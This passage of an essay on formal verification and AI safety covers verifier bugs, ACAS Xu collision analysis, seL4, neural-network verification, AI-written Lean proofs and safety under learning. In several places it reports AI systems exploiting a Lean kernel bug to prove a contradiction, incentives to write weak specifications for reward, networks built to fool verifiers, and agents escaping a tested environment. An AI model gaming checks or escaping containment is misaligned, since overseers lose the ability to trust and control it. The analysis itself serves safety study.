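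Hatfield-Dodds predicted that nobody would try to build a formally verified lock, or that the attempt would fail because the lock couldn't be designed, couldn't be manufactured or could be picked. Omohundro declined to bet, saying he had argued only that such projects should happen. Another advocate, apparently Goldhaber, staked $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000. Hatfield-Dodds wins if, by the end of 2026, there is no formally verified design or makers have produced fewer than three working copies. If the copies exist, experts who know the design have until the end of 2027 to pick one. The lock must also allow at least a thousand different keys.

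At those stakes, the advocate needed a probability of success above about 9% to expect a profit. He later wrote that his probability had fallen below 10% because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. No result seems to have been announced by early December 2026. If the deadline passes without a lock, Hatfield-Dodds will have been right about what people would do, but that outcome will be poor evidence about whether such a lock is possible.

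Another forecast in the same post was much more accurate. Goldhaber and Omohundro reported in 2024 that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD within about two years. In October 2026, OpenAI released more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by AI, many with proofs a computer could check. Dickson had also expected AI to get better at proofs, but not to help nearly as much with models and data, so the disagreement is now about the parts of a safety argument that a theorem prover cannot settle.

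### What a checked proof still depends on

Kang and Kim divide those parts into four. After a computer has accepted a proof of safety, the deployed system is safe only if:

- the verifier accepts nothing but valid proofs
- the mathematical theory behind the proof is consistent
- the definitions in the proof capture what people mean by "safe"
- the deployed system can do nothing that the model cannot

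They would like engineers to know which of the four they are relying on, because the next failure will come from there.

Verifiers do have bugs. Lean is a widely used proof checker whose small core, the kernel, makes the final check on every proof. In 2026 its developers fixed a kernel error that someone had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later release fixed three more, one of which an OpenAI agent had used to write two proofs of a contradiction. Anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that exploited this error could have produced an accepted proof that any given car was safe. People who write proofs in good faith are unlikely to stumble on such a bug, but an AI rewarded for proofs that pass has an incentive to look for one. Running proofs through a second, independently written checker is a fairly easy precaution.

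Consistency is less of a worry. Suppose a theory proved that a program never fails, and the program did fail. The theory could also prove that it fails, by working through the failing run step by step, so it would prove a contradiction. A safety theorem of this kind is therefore true as long as the theory is consistent. Gödel showed that no consistent theory with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so some trust is unavoidable. But every proof in the theory shares this assumption, which mathematicians have studied for about a century. None of the failures described below came from an inconsistent theory.

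### The right proof of the wrong property

Definitions have caused more trouble. ACAS Xu gives an unmanned aircraft turning advice when another aircraft comes close. Its designers first computed the advice as a very large table, then proposed neural networks that would reproduce the table in a thousandth of the space. An early prototype used 45 networks, each with six layers of 50 units. Every second, it used one of them to determine whether the aircraft should fly on or turn left or right at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second.

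These networks became a standard test for verifiers. One property that researchers checked was that the network outputs a command to turn whenever an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved it for all 42 networks to which it applied. But a network that alternated each second between a hard left and a hard right would also satisfy this property, and the aircraft would still fly into the intruder.

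Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, checked the property that matters, that the aircraft do not collide, by analyzing the networks together with the motion of both aircraft. They made the generous assumptions that the sensors are perfect, the aircraft obeys instantly, and the intruder flies straight at a constant speed. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet (ten nautical miles) apart, and the system fails if they come within 500 feet of each other at the same height. Two aircraft meeting head-on, each at the top speed of 1,200 feet per second, would close ten nautical miles in about 25 seconds.

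Bak and Tran worked backwards from the collisions:

1. They divided all the possible collision states into small cells.
2. For each cell, they calculated every state from which the aircraft could have arrived there one second later.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept the ones in which a network really would have given the necessary instruction.
4. They repeated this until no states were left, or until the trail led back to two aircraft that were still out of range. In the second case, the system can steer an aircraft from a safe distance into a collision.

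There are infinitely many states, so the researchers rounded the positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the networks. A computer can then run a network on every rounded input, whatever the network's size or design. When the rounded system turned out to be unsafe, they rounded more finely until they found cases in which the original networks also caused collisions.

A failure under such favorable assumptions is more informative than a proof would have been. Noisy sensors and a turning intruder might prevent a particular collision, but nobody would rely on them to make the system safe. The result concerns an early prototype.

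Dickson's objection explains little of this, because the physics was simple geometry and no law of nature was missing. The earlier proofs covered single decisions, but the danger lay in a sequence of them, and a more ambitious formal analysis exposed the mistake. Bak and Tran also showed that the rounded system can be proved safe under tighter limits on the aircraft's speed. Engineers could follow Omohundro's advice by building the rounding into the aircraft, so that the proof would cover the networks as they actually run. Even then, the model could miss a collision, because it checks for them only once a second and two aircraft closing at top speed would cross the 1,000-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran say that the method could be extended to cover the time between checks.

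### Verified networks on real processors

A proof about the model can also fail to hold for the deployed system because computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, representable numbers near 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. Adding 1 to 10¹⁶ therefore leaves it unchanged, and subtracting 10¹⁶ then gives 0, whereas subtracting 10¹⁶ first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors add long lists of numbers in parallel, and the order can vary between machines or even between runs.

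Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in 2021 that an attacker can use rounding errors to get around a verifier's guarantee. The verifier they used certifies that no change to an image below a certain size will alter a classifier's answer. They adjusted an image's brightness until the verifier could only just certify it, then used rounding errors to find changes within the certified limit that did alter the answer. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász and colleagues went further by building networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic and behave differently in deployment, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable.

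In the discussion of the lock, Omohundro said that rounding is no obstacle in principle, since a proof can use ranges guaranteed to contain the computed value. Another participant replied that for a large language model these ranges would grow too wide to be useful, and that in practice people have to assume no attacker controls the rounding. Hatfield-Dodds considers any conclusion irrelevant if it treats a computer's numbers as exact, but that is too strong for a small controller. If a steering command must stay below 5 degrees and the verifier proves that it stays below 4, an error of a millionth of a degree makes no difference. The engineers still need to know that the error is that small, and Szász and colleagues built networks designed to make it larger.

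### Bugs at the edges

We know most about where verified systems fail from ordinary software, because people have examined it closely. In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues published a study of three distributed systems (programs that keep data consistent across several computers) whose developers had proved them correct. They read and tested the code and found 16 bugs. Some crashed servers and others returned wrong results.

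Eleven of the bugs were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. In one case, a server that could not open its saved data, for whatever reason, assumed there was none and carried on. Three bugs were in the specifications, and two were in the tools that ran the verification. These cover three of Kang and Kim's four places, all except the mathematical theory.

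Fonseca and colleagues spent months looking for errors in the protocols, the rules by which the computers reach agreement, and found none. Protocols are hard to get right, and bug reports for similar unverified systems did include protocol errors. The proofs had removed the kind of bug they covered. The remaining bugs were concentrated in a small amount of code, so the team wrote a testing tool for that code, which could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

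Gaps between a model and the world matter more in security, because an attacker needs only one. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an environment that OpenAI had tested and validated. Kang and Kim argue that even a valid proof about the model behind those tests would not have prevented the escape.

### Where the proofs held

The C compiler CompCert comes with a proof that if a program has a well-defined meaning, the machine code does only what the program allows. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues reported testing it and mainstream compilers on randomly generated programs. Over three years they found more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs came from a part that the proof did not yet cover and from an incomplete description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. The researchers found no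 wrong code from CompCert's verified core in about six years of processor time, while other compilers had many errors in the same area.

The operating-system kernel seL4 is the best-known example. A kernel controls which programs may use which parts of a computer, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else. When Gerwin Klein and colleagues published their proof in 2009, seL4 had about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took around 20 person-years. Testing had found 16 defects in the code, and work on the proof found another 144. The kernel later ran on the helicopter in the HACMS programme. Attackers who started with full control of a less critical part of the system could crash that part but not break out of it.

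The proof of seL4 assumes that the processor works as documented. In January 2018, researchers announced Meltdown, a flaw in many Intel processors that let programs read memory they weren't allowed to access. seL4's developers had to add a workaround for those chips, although the flaw was not in their code. Lee separates engineering models from scientific ones because engineers can work around a chip that departs from its model, but they can't do the same for a pedestrian.

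## Verifying the network, or only what it produces

Lee judged in 2024 that formal methods can handle only very small neural networks and will not catch up with modern AI. Since then, some researchers have kept trying to prove properties of networks, while others check only what a network produces. Checking the output works well when it is a mathematical proof or a computer program.

### Two neurons by hand

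An earlier example described a network whose steering commands never exceed 4 degrees, and a verifier that could show only that they stay below 6 when the limit was 5. A network with two neurons is enough to produce this situation. Its input is a single sensor reading, x, between −2 and 2, and both neurons are ReLU units:

- neuron 1 outputs x + 1, or 0 if that is negative
- neuron 2 outputs x, or 0 if that is negative
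- the steering command is 4 × neuron 1 − 8 × neuron 2

The quickest method carries a range of values through the network. Since x + 1 lies between −1 and 3, neuron 1 outputs between 0 and 3, and neuron 2 outputs between 0 and 2. The command therefore cannot exceed 4 × 3 − 8 × 0, or 12. This bound is correct but far too loose, because neuron 1 outputs 3 only when x is 2, and neuron 2 outputs 0 only when x is 0 or less.

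Linear bound propagation gives a tighter bound because it keeps each neuron's bounds as functions of x. It encloses each neuron's output between straight lines. Neuron 1's output is at most 0.75(x + 2), the line that joins its outputs at the two ends of the range. Neuron 2's output is at least kx, for any k between 0 and 1. The command is therefore at most 3x + 6 − 8kx. The verifier can choose k, and 3/8 gives the lowest bound, 6, because it cancels x.

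Six is still above the limit, so the verifier splits the problem into cases and bounds each one separately, a method called branch-and-bound:

- If x is 0 or less, neuron 2 outputs 0. Now x + 1 lies between −1 and 1, so neuron 1 is at most (x + 2)/2 and the command is at most 2x + 4, which never exceeds 4.
- If x is 0 or more, both neurons pass their numbers on, and the command is 4(x + 1) − 8x = 4 − 4x, which never exceeds 4 either.

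Both cases stay below 5, which completes the proof. If the limit had been 3, no amount of splitting would have produced a proof, because the command is exactly 4 at x = 0. The verifier would have found that counterexample.

Each split can double the number of cases, which is consistent with the general problem being NP-complete. Good bounds keep the number down by settling many cases early.

### From 300 neurons to 138 million parameters

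In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues published Reluplex, the program they used to check the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. Each network has 300 neurons and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Reluplex took seconds to days to answer a question, and some runs never finished. The same networks are now a routine exercise in an annual contest. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports a time limit of 116 seconds per question.

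Each question in the contest consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, gets nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer, so guessing is a poor strategy. Eleven teams entered in 2026, up from eight in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 contest had 3,618 questions about 553 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the two methods above, runs them on a graphics processor and tunes slopes such as k automatically.

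| Benchmark | What the network does | Parameters | Average time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | recognizes certain kinds of sentence | 4,000 | 20 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | gives an aircraft turning advice | 13,000 | 116 seconds |
| TinyImageNet | classifies small photographs | 3.6 million | 100 seconds |
| VGGNet16 | classifies photographs | 138 million | 20 minutes |

The largest of these networks has over 10,000 times as many parameters as the ones Katz and colleagues studied, so verifiers are no longer tried only on "very small" networks. But the parameter count exaggerates the progress, because the properties are mostly very local. For an image classifier, the verifier usually starts from one picture and tries to prove that no small change to it alters the answer. In a benchmark for indoor robots, the small change is a camera movement of about a hundredth of a millimetre. The contest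 also includes proofs that cover every state of a system, for neural safety certificates like those that Henzinger's group trains, but those networks have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters and at most six inputs.

Kaulen measured how many such questions a leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, can settle. He trained six image classifiers with methods meant to make them easy to verify, then gave the verifier 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 questions about them. It settled 95%, either by proof or by counterexample, though for one network 14% remained open. For the best network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, it found proofs for 66% of the test images when each colour value could change by 2 steps out of 255. That network classified only 84% of the unaltered images correctly, whereas ordinary networks manage more than 95%, so making it easier to verify had made it considerably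 less accurate.

Frontier language models are far larger still. Their developers rarely publish sizes, but Kimi K2, an open model from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16. Lee is therefore right that nobody can verify such a model as a whole today. His prediction that nobody ever will is harder to judge. The size of the networks that verifiers can handle has already grown by a factor of more than 7,000 in nine years, but only for questions about tiny changes to an input, and it isn't obvious what counts as a tiny change to a sentence.

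### What a shorter proof gives up

In the two-neuron example, one quick pass gave a bound of 12, the straight lines gave 6, and treating two cases separately gave 4, so more work produced a tighter bound. In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues studied this trade-off in small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each model in their main example reads four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and must output the largest. The obvious way to prove a model's accuracy is to run it on all 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, and count the correct answers.

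Someone who understands how the model works can avoid most of that work. Roughly, these models attend more to larger numbers and then copy what they attended to. A proof can establish both facts from the weights and derive a minimum accuracy without trying every input. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs required more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds.

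Their main obstacle was noise in the weights that followed no pattern anyone could describe. Suppose a calculation contains 100 random errors of 0.01, some positive and some negative. They typically add up to about 0.1, because most of them cancel, but a short proof that uses only their size has to allow for a total of 1. Over several layers, such allowances can make the bound so loose that it guarantees almost nothing.

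Later that year, Wilson Wu and colleagues applied the approach to networks that had learned to combine two rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 rearrangements, which make 14,400 pairs. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every pair, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained. This was a modest saving on a tiny problem, whereas a 1,000-token prompt drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possibilities. A proof about a language model would therefore have to be short, and it would need an understanding of the model that nobody has.

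### The Riemann hypothesis and its checkers

The most famous work by Claude, Anthropic's AI model, could be checked without understanding Claude itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, which would take about 197 days to read at a line a second without stopping.

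Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, describes a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. A computer normally does this. It took the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) only until the next day to certify the result, on four grounds:

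1. The statement is right. It comes from Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, where specialists had already vetted it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it and obtained the same exported proof.
3. The code proves that statement and not a similar one. Two independent programs compared them.
4. The proof is valid. Several checkers by different programmers accepted it, and two of these checkers come with their own proof, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false one.

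The AI had no part in the first of these. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), sixteen months before anyone had a proof, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit what Claude could prove.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) details some of the checks. The proof has 175,187 modules and relies only on Lean's three standard axioms, and one independent checker checked all of it in under half an hour. Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which would have been a weak point if other people had not repeated the work separately. The checkers read an inert copy of the proof so that malicious code in the original could not interfere with them.

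The communities declare "full confidence" in the proof, but this is not certainty in the strict sense of a probability of exactly 1. Running several checkers makes sense only if one of them might be wrong, as Lean's own kernel had been earlier in the year. Still, probably few, if any, safety claims about a car deserve as much confidence.

OpenAI's results from the month before were checked less completely. According to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, around 45% of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean code. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none with Lean code, over a sign error. Three is too few to compare error rates, but Lean rejects this sort of mistake, which a tired reader can overlook.

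For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not even state the paper's main result. One manuscript announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw a Lean file beside the paper might easily assume that Lean had verified the proof of the conjecture.

Checking can also take a lot of computing power. Xena's *FLT* (2026) reports that when Anthropic asked its author to examine Anthropic's 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he ran out of memory and had to borrow a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

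### Programs that arrive with proofs

The same arrangement works for software, where it matters more for safety. An AI writes a program together with a proof that it meets its specification, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. ARIA observes that AI agents can now write more software in an hour than a human team used to write in months, but that the ability to verify it has lagged behind. If every proof took as much labour as seL4's, nobody could verify much of what AI now writes.

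AI is reducing the effort that verification takes. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes a fleet of AI agents building a verified system that extends from the application down to the chip. Projects of this kind, such as seL4 and CompCert, took expert teams years. Every mathematical claim in the work has a proof that a computer has checked and anyone can replay. The paper's main finding is that verification is now fast enough that it no longer slows development. People could hardly use code produced on this scale without a checker to catch the agents' mistakes.

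*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) introduces Keystone, one of the cybersecurity projects funded by ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme. Keystone aims to produce verified software for serving language models to many customers at once. A proof could show that one customer's queries never leak to another who shares the same graphics processor. It would not show whether the model's answers are true. In June 2026 Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving published a survey of formal-methods experts on this sort of work. According to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026), they asked whether formal methods could do much to secure the infrastructure that AI runs on, a far narrower question than whether anyone can verify the AI itself.

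AI has also begun to write the tools that verify networks. Vibecheck, the runner-up in the 2026 contest, took two months to build with Claude Code. If such a tool reports that a property fails, anyone can confirm it by running the network once on the counterexample, but users have to trust the tool when it reports that the property holds. The organizers therefore include questions whose answers they know, some with hidden counterexamples that are hard to find.

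*TorchLean* (2026) offers a better safeguard by having Lean check the bounds that fast, unverified code computes for a network on a graphics processor. For the two-neuron network, a certificate could consist of the split at x = 0 and the straight lines for each half, and the checker would only have to multiply them out. This proves a theorem about the network as Lean represents it, but the copy that runs on a real processor may round its numbers differently. Checking a certificate removes the need to trust the verifier, but someone still has to find the certificate, which is the hard part for a large network.

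### Prediction finds the proof and logic checks it

These results bear on Lee's thesis that people invented logic because it improved their predictions. Claude began as a program that predicts the next token and later produced one of the longest pieces of strict logic in existence. This is much stronger evidence that reasoning can develop from prediction than Lee's 2024 example of GPT-4 simplifying an algebraic expression.

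It doesn't show that prediction was enough. Developers also train such models by rewarding answers that pass an automatic check, so logic played some part in the training, and Alpöge guided the search for the proof. A machine's training is also weak evidence about how logic arose in people.

The proof's reliability does not depend on where Claude's abilities came from. A proof checker is ordinary software that does not learn, and it would check the same 17 million lines in the same way whoever or whatever wrote them. An unreliable but very capable system can therefore produce results that deserve almost complete confidence, which weakens "pick one" considerably.

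This example doesn't refute Lee's claim that the certainty of logic cannot be about intelligent systems, because the Riemann hypothesis is about numbers. The modest theorems about networks are better counterexamples. A proof that a classifier gives the same answer for every picture within some range is about a learned system, wherever logic comes from. Lee could answer that an image classifier isn't intelligent. But if a system stops counting as intelligent once someone has proved something about it, no result could count against his claim.

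### Properties that nobody has written down

Verifying a network and checking its output both require an exact statement of what to prove. Mathematicians have had one for the Riemann hypothesis for well over a century, but there is no agreed statement of "causes no harm". Most ordinary software has no precise specification either, a problem described in *Specifications Don't Exist*, a 2025 essay by Mike Dodds of the company Galois.

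People often verify something related instead. European law requires a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when someone asks, and part of the safeNLP benchmark concerns this duty. Its designers wrote several versions of each relevant sentence, used a language model to turn them into lists of numbers, and drew the smallest box that contains them all. The verifier then tries to prove that a small separate network with 128 hidden neurons classifies every point in the box correctly. Some points in the box may not correspond to any sentence, and a new way of asking the question may fall outside it. The proof also doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers or the chatbot's reply.

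It is easier to notice that a specification demands too much than that it demands too little. Xena's example of the first mistake is a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. The claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 is then false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts this as a well-formed statement, but no valid proof of it exists, so anyone who tried to prove it would soon discover the error. When a specification demands too little, the proof can succeed without revealing the mistake. For example, if a sorting program is required only to produce output that is in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, and a proof checker will accept the proof.

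The main danger in letting an AI write specifications as well as programs is that it will write weak specifications. If its developers reward it for proofs that pass, this is the easiest way to earn the reward, and the AI may do it without intending to deceive. *Accountable partial understanding* (2026) accepts that AI can help produce specifications and proofs, but insists that people must be able to inspect them independently.

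Inspection can be a large job even in pure mathematics. The company Axiom recently produced a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions. Xena reports no one claiming to have checked them all carefully, and gives the proof's success as the best evidence that they are right. That success rules out some errors but not others. If a definition had left a group off the list, the theorem would be false and Axiom could not have proved it. If a definition were loose enough to let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker but still true, and the proof would still go through.

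Engineers can guard against weak specifications by testing them on programs they know to be bad. A sorting specification that accepts the empty list fails such a test. With Hatfield-Dodds's testing library, programmers can skip the full specification and check a few properties directly against the code. The equivalent test for a specification of harm would be to list actions it allows and ask people whether any are harmful. People would often disagree, and an AI that acts in the world can do things that nobody thought to list.

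## Does a guarantee survive learning in deployment?

A proof about a system may no longer apply once the system changes. Gumbau Mezquita showed that no general method can tell whether a system that can rewrite itself in any way will stay safe. But most systems change in more limited ways. The driving algorithm may learn while its monitor stays the same, the monitor may depend on a learned model, or the developers may replace the whole system with a new version.

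### When only the controller learns

The braking theorem doesn't depend on how the driving algorithm chooses its proposals, so retraining the algorithm can't invalidate it. Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues tried a similar arrangement on a small four-rotor helicopter in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017). The vehicle had to alternate between hovering 1.5 metres and 10 centimetres above the floor. Its learning controller began in mid-air with every weight set to zero, so at first it let the vehicle fall.

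A fixed safety controller took over near the floor and applied full thrust, and the vehicle never hit the floor. For a while it hovered just above the ground as the safety controller and the learner alternated. After about 40 seconds the learner managed to climb, and after a minute it was roughly following the target heights.

The overrides slowed the learning, because the data from an override doesn't show what the learner's own commands would have done.

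Such a guarantee also depends on perception, which an update may change. The helicopter got its position from a motion-capture system, which learning did not affect. In a car, the update that retrains the driving algorithm may also retrain the network that measures the distance to the queue ahead. The monitor's code stays the same, but the evidence that its inputs are accurate applies only to the old network. To keep the guarantee, engineers would have to leave that network unchanged or test it again after every update.

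### When the safety model is learned too

A monitor could be less cautious if it learned about its surroundings, but its guarantee would then depend on what it had learned.

Fisac and colleagues' model of vertical flight has a term, d, for everything the equations leave out, such as airflow near the floor. The size of d depends on the vehicle's height and speed in an unknown way. The software learns about it as follows:

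1. It calculates past values of d by subtracting the acceleration that the model predicted from the acceleration it measured.
2. It fits a Gaussian process to these values. This statistical method estimates d at every height and speed, with a standard deviation that is small near the data and large far from it.
3. It takes the range within 1.96 standard deviations of each estimate, which should contain d with a probability of 95%.
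4. It computes the safe set, which contains every state from which the vehicle can avoid the floor and ceiling even if d always takes the worst value in its range.

The learner may do anything inside the safe set, and the safety controller acts at the edge. Suppose the vehicle is descending at 2 metres per second, and full thrust would slow it at 5 metres per second squared if d were zero. If d could reduce that deceleration by 1.5, the vehicle needs 2²/(2 × 3.5), or 0.57 metres, to stop. If the data show that d can reduce it by only 0.5, the vehicle needs 0.44 metres and can safely fly lower.

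Computing a new safe set can take seconds or minutes, which is too slow if the model has just turned out to be wrong. So the software also keeps recalculating the probability that d is within the range used for the current safe set. Suppose the estimate of d was 0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives a range of ±0.98. If new measurements move the estimate to 0.6, the probability that d is in the old range falls from 95% to 78%. When this probability drops below a chosen threshold, the safety controller takes over, even if the system is in the middle of the safe set.

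The helicopter needed this protection almost at once. After 10 seconds of flight, the software computed a new safe set from its first data, but this set was too large. The helicopter soon measured values of d near the edge of the expected range, and the safety controller repeatedly kept it away from the floor. With 20 seconds of data, the software computed a smaller safe set, still larger than the original cautious one, and the overrides triggered by low confidence stopped.

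In another test, the researchers turned on a fan that the model did not include. The vehicle avoided the disturbed air near the floor when it used the confidence check, but hit the ground repeatedly when it did not.

The fan test went beyond what the theory covers. Fisac and colleagues assume that d depends only on the vehicle's state, but the fan changed d even when the vehicle's height and speed stayed the same. The check worked because the vehicle detected the change while it could still retreat. A sudden gust close to the floor might not have left enough time.

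Their 95% also applies to each state separately. If a flight passed through 20 states with independent errors, d would be in range at all of them only 36% of the time. Errors at neighbouring states are usually related, so the real figure would be higher, but it is hard to compute. Fisac and colleagues describe a check that would give a probability of staying safe for the whole flight, but the helicopter used a faster one that guarantees safety only locally. The calculations also become much harder with more variables, and the helicopter had only two, height and vertical speed.

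### Keeping several models and dropping the false ones

In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Fulton and Platzer start with a list of candidate models instead of one adjustable model. Each candidate has its own proof, with a controller monitor and a model monitor like those in their 2018 method. In each cycle, the software discards every model that doesn't fit what has just happened. The learner then chooses among the actions that all the remaining models permit.

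Suppose the car with a half-second reaction time has three candidate models, with braking strengths of 5 metres per second squared on a dry road, 3.5 on a wet road and 2 on an icy one. At 20 metres per second, the car needs 54, 73 or 121 metres respectively before it may accelerate. At first it has to keep the 121 metres needed for ice. If it brakes and slows at 4 metres per second squared, that is more than the wet or icy model allows, so both are ruled out and 54 metres is enough.

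Fulton and Platzer prove that if one of the candidate models is accurate, every state the system reaches is safe. An accurate model always fits the observations, so the software never discards it, and every action has to pass that model's safety test. In a variant, the software prioritizes safe actions that would rule out a model.

They compared this with the 2018 method, which lifts its restrictions when its only model fails. In a simulated car-following task, an unknown factor changed how strongly the car responded to commands. Over 1,000 training episodes, the old method had 204 crashes, while the new one had none and earned more reward. Because the correct factor was among the candidates, the theorem guaranteed no crashes, but it did not guarantee the higher reward.

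Discarding a model has the same effect as giving it a probability of 0. If the dry road later becomes icy, the car no longer has a model for ice. The theorem avoids this by assuming that one candidate model is accurate throughout. In a second simulation, a car crossed an intersection and then met a pedestrian, and the software restored all the candidate models between the two tasks. This is safe only if the first task ends in a state that is a safe starting point under every model.

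A single faulty sensor reading could also eliminate the true model, unless the designers had included sensor noise in it. And there must always be an action that every remaining model permits. There may be no such action if one model requires the car to brake for a pedestrian and another forbids braking because a lorry is close behind.

### Reusing an old proof

When developers replace the whole system, they can verify the new version from scratch, or they may be able to adapt the old proof. Fulton and Platzer built their candidate models by adapting proofs, using a method they call a verification-preserving model update. It takes a model and a script that proves the model safe, and produces modified versions of both.

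Suppose engineers find that the brakes can fall short of their rated strength B by as much as w. The update replaces B with B − w in the equations, the controller and the invariant, which becomes d ≥ v²/(2(B − w)), where d is the distance to the critical position. The proof steps stay the same, and the theorem prover can rerun them automatically. Other updates add noise to the motion, make a stationary obstacle move in a circle, or introduce simple equations learned from recorded data.

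This works because the model has separate parts that an engineer can name. A neural network usually has no such parts, so another approach is to determine in advance how far its weights may move. For example, the two-neuron network from the previous section had a steering command of 4 × neuron 1 − 8 × neuron 2 and a limit of 5 degrees. Suppose training replaces 4 and 8 with a and b. When the input x is negative, neuron 2 outputs 0 and the command is at most a, provided a isn't negative. When x is between 0 and 2, the command is a + (a − b)x, and its largest value is either a, at x = 0, or 3a − 2b, at x = 2. The command therefore stays within the limit for every a between 0 and 5 and every b of at least 5.

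If a training step would produce a = 5.6 and b = 7, the software moves a back to 5, the nearest permitted value. Training can continue indefinitely without a new proof. But the network can't reach weights outside the region, even safe ones such as a = 4 and b = 4.

*Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) shows how to compute such regions for larger networks, including foundation models that developers adapt to new tasks. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies the idea to reinforcement learning and certifies every policy in the region, whereas a shield can make any policy safe by overriding it but leaves the policy itself uncertified. However, the certificate covers a safety property of the original task, so a proof that a robot won't fall on level floors doesn't apply if it moves to a building with stairs.

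*In-Cell Learning* (2026) argues that the main drawback of continual learning in deployment is the loss of certification, not the computing time. A released language model accumulates benchmark results, security reviews and sometimes an external sign-off, all of which apply to one particular file. The paper proposes a way for the model to keep learning while the file stays the same, and proves that training cannot move the weights outside a permitted set. But a model that has learned something new must answer at least some questions differently, so a review of its answers might no longer be valid even though a certificate for the file would be.

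### Rewriting only on proof

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) extends the idea of proved updates to a whole program, which can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The program starts with an ordinary method for its task and a routine that searches for proofs, using axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, its environment and the utility it should maximize. It makes a rewrite when the search finds a proof that doing so now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program alone. The rewrite may replace the search routine itself.

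If the program is left unchanged, it keeps searching for rewrites, so the proof must also show that waiting for a better one is not worth it. This is why Schmidhuber calls a rewrite with such a proof globally optimal.

The machine's rewrites are optimal only relative to its axioms. The manufacturer can supply axioms about the hardware, but a proof that a rewrite improves driving also needs axioms about traffic. The traffic axioms may include probabilities, so the machine doesn't have to predict what each pedestrian will do. But if the axioms are false, a valid proof can support a harmful rewrite.

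Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and says that in such cases "humans cannot do much either". But engineers often improve systems without proofs, by trying a change and measuring the result.

### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a logical difficulty for agents that act only on proof. Suppose an agent does something only after proving, in a mathematical theory T, that it is safe. The agent is considering whether to build a successor that finds proofs faster but follows the same rule. It can't predict everything the successor will do, so it needs a general argument:

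1. The successor will do something only if T proves that it is safe.
2. If T proves that something is safe, then it is safe.
3. Therefore everything the successor does will be safe.

The agent has to prove step 2 in T. A theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955 implies that T can prove "if T proves S, then S" only when T can already prove S. T could therefore prove step 2 for every action only if it could prove that every action is safe, including driving into the queue. An agent with a sensible theory can't complete the argument, even though step 2 may look obvious to a person.

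The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker theory, if T can prove that theory reliable. But that agent could in turn approve only a successor with a still weaker theory, so each generation could prove less than the last. *New report* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented further work on the problem by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares.

This obstacle matters less for a car than for an AI that has to approve its own successors without help, because people can check each new version with a fixed proof checker. Their reasons for trusting the checker don't have to be provable in the checker's own theory. An agent can also avoid step 2 by proving something that doesn't depend on how its successor reasons, such as that all the successor's commands pass through the braking controller.

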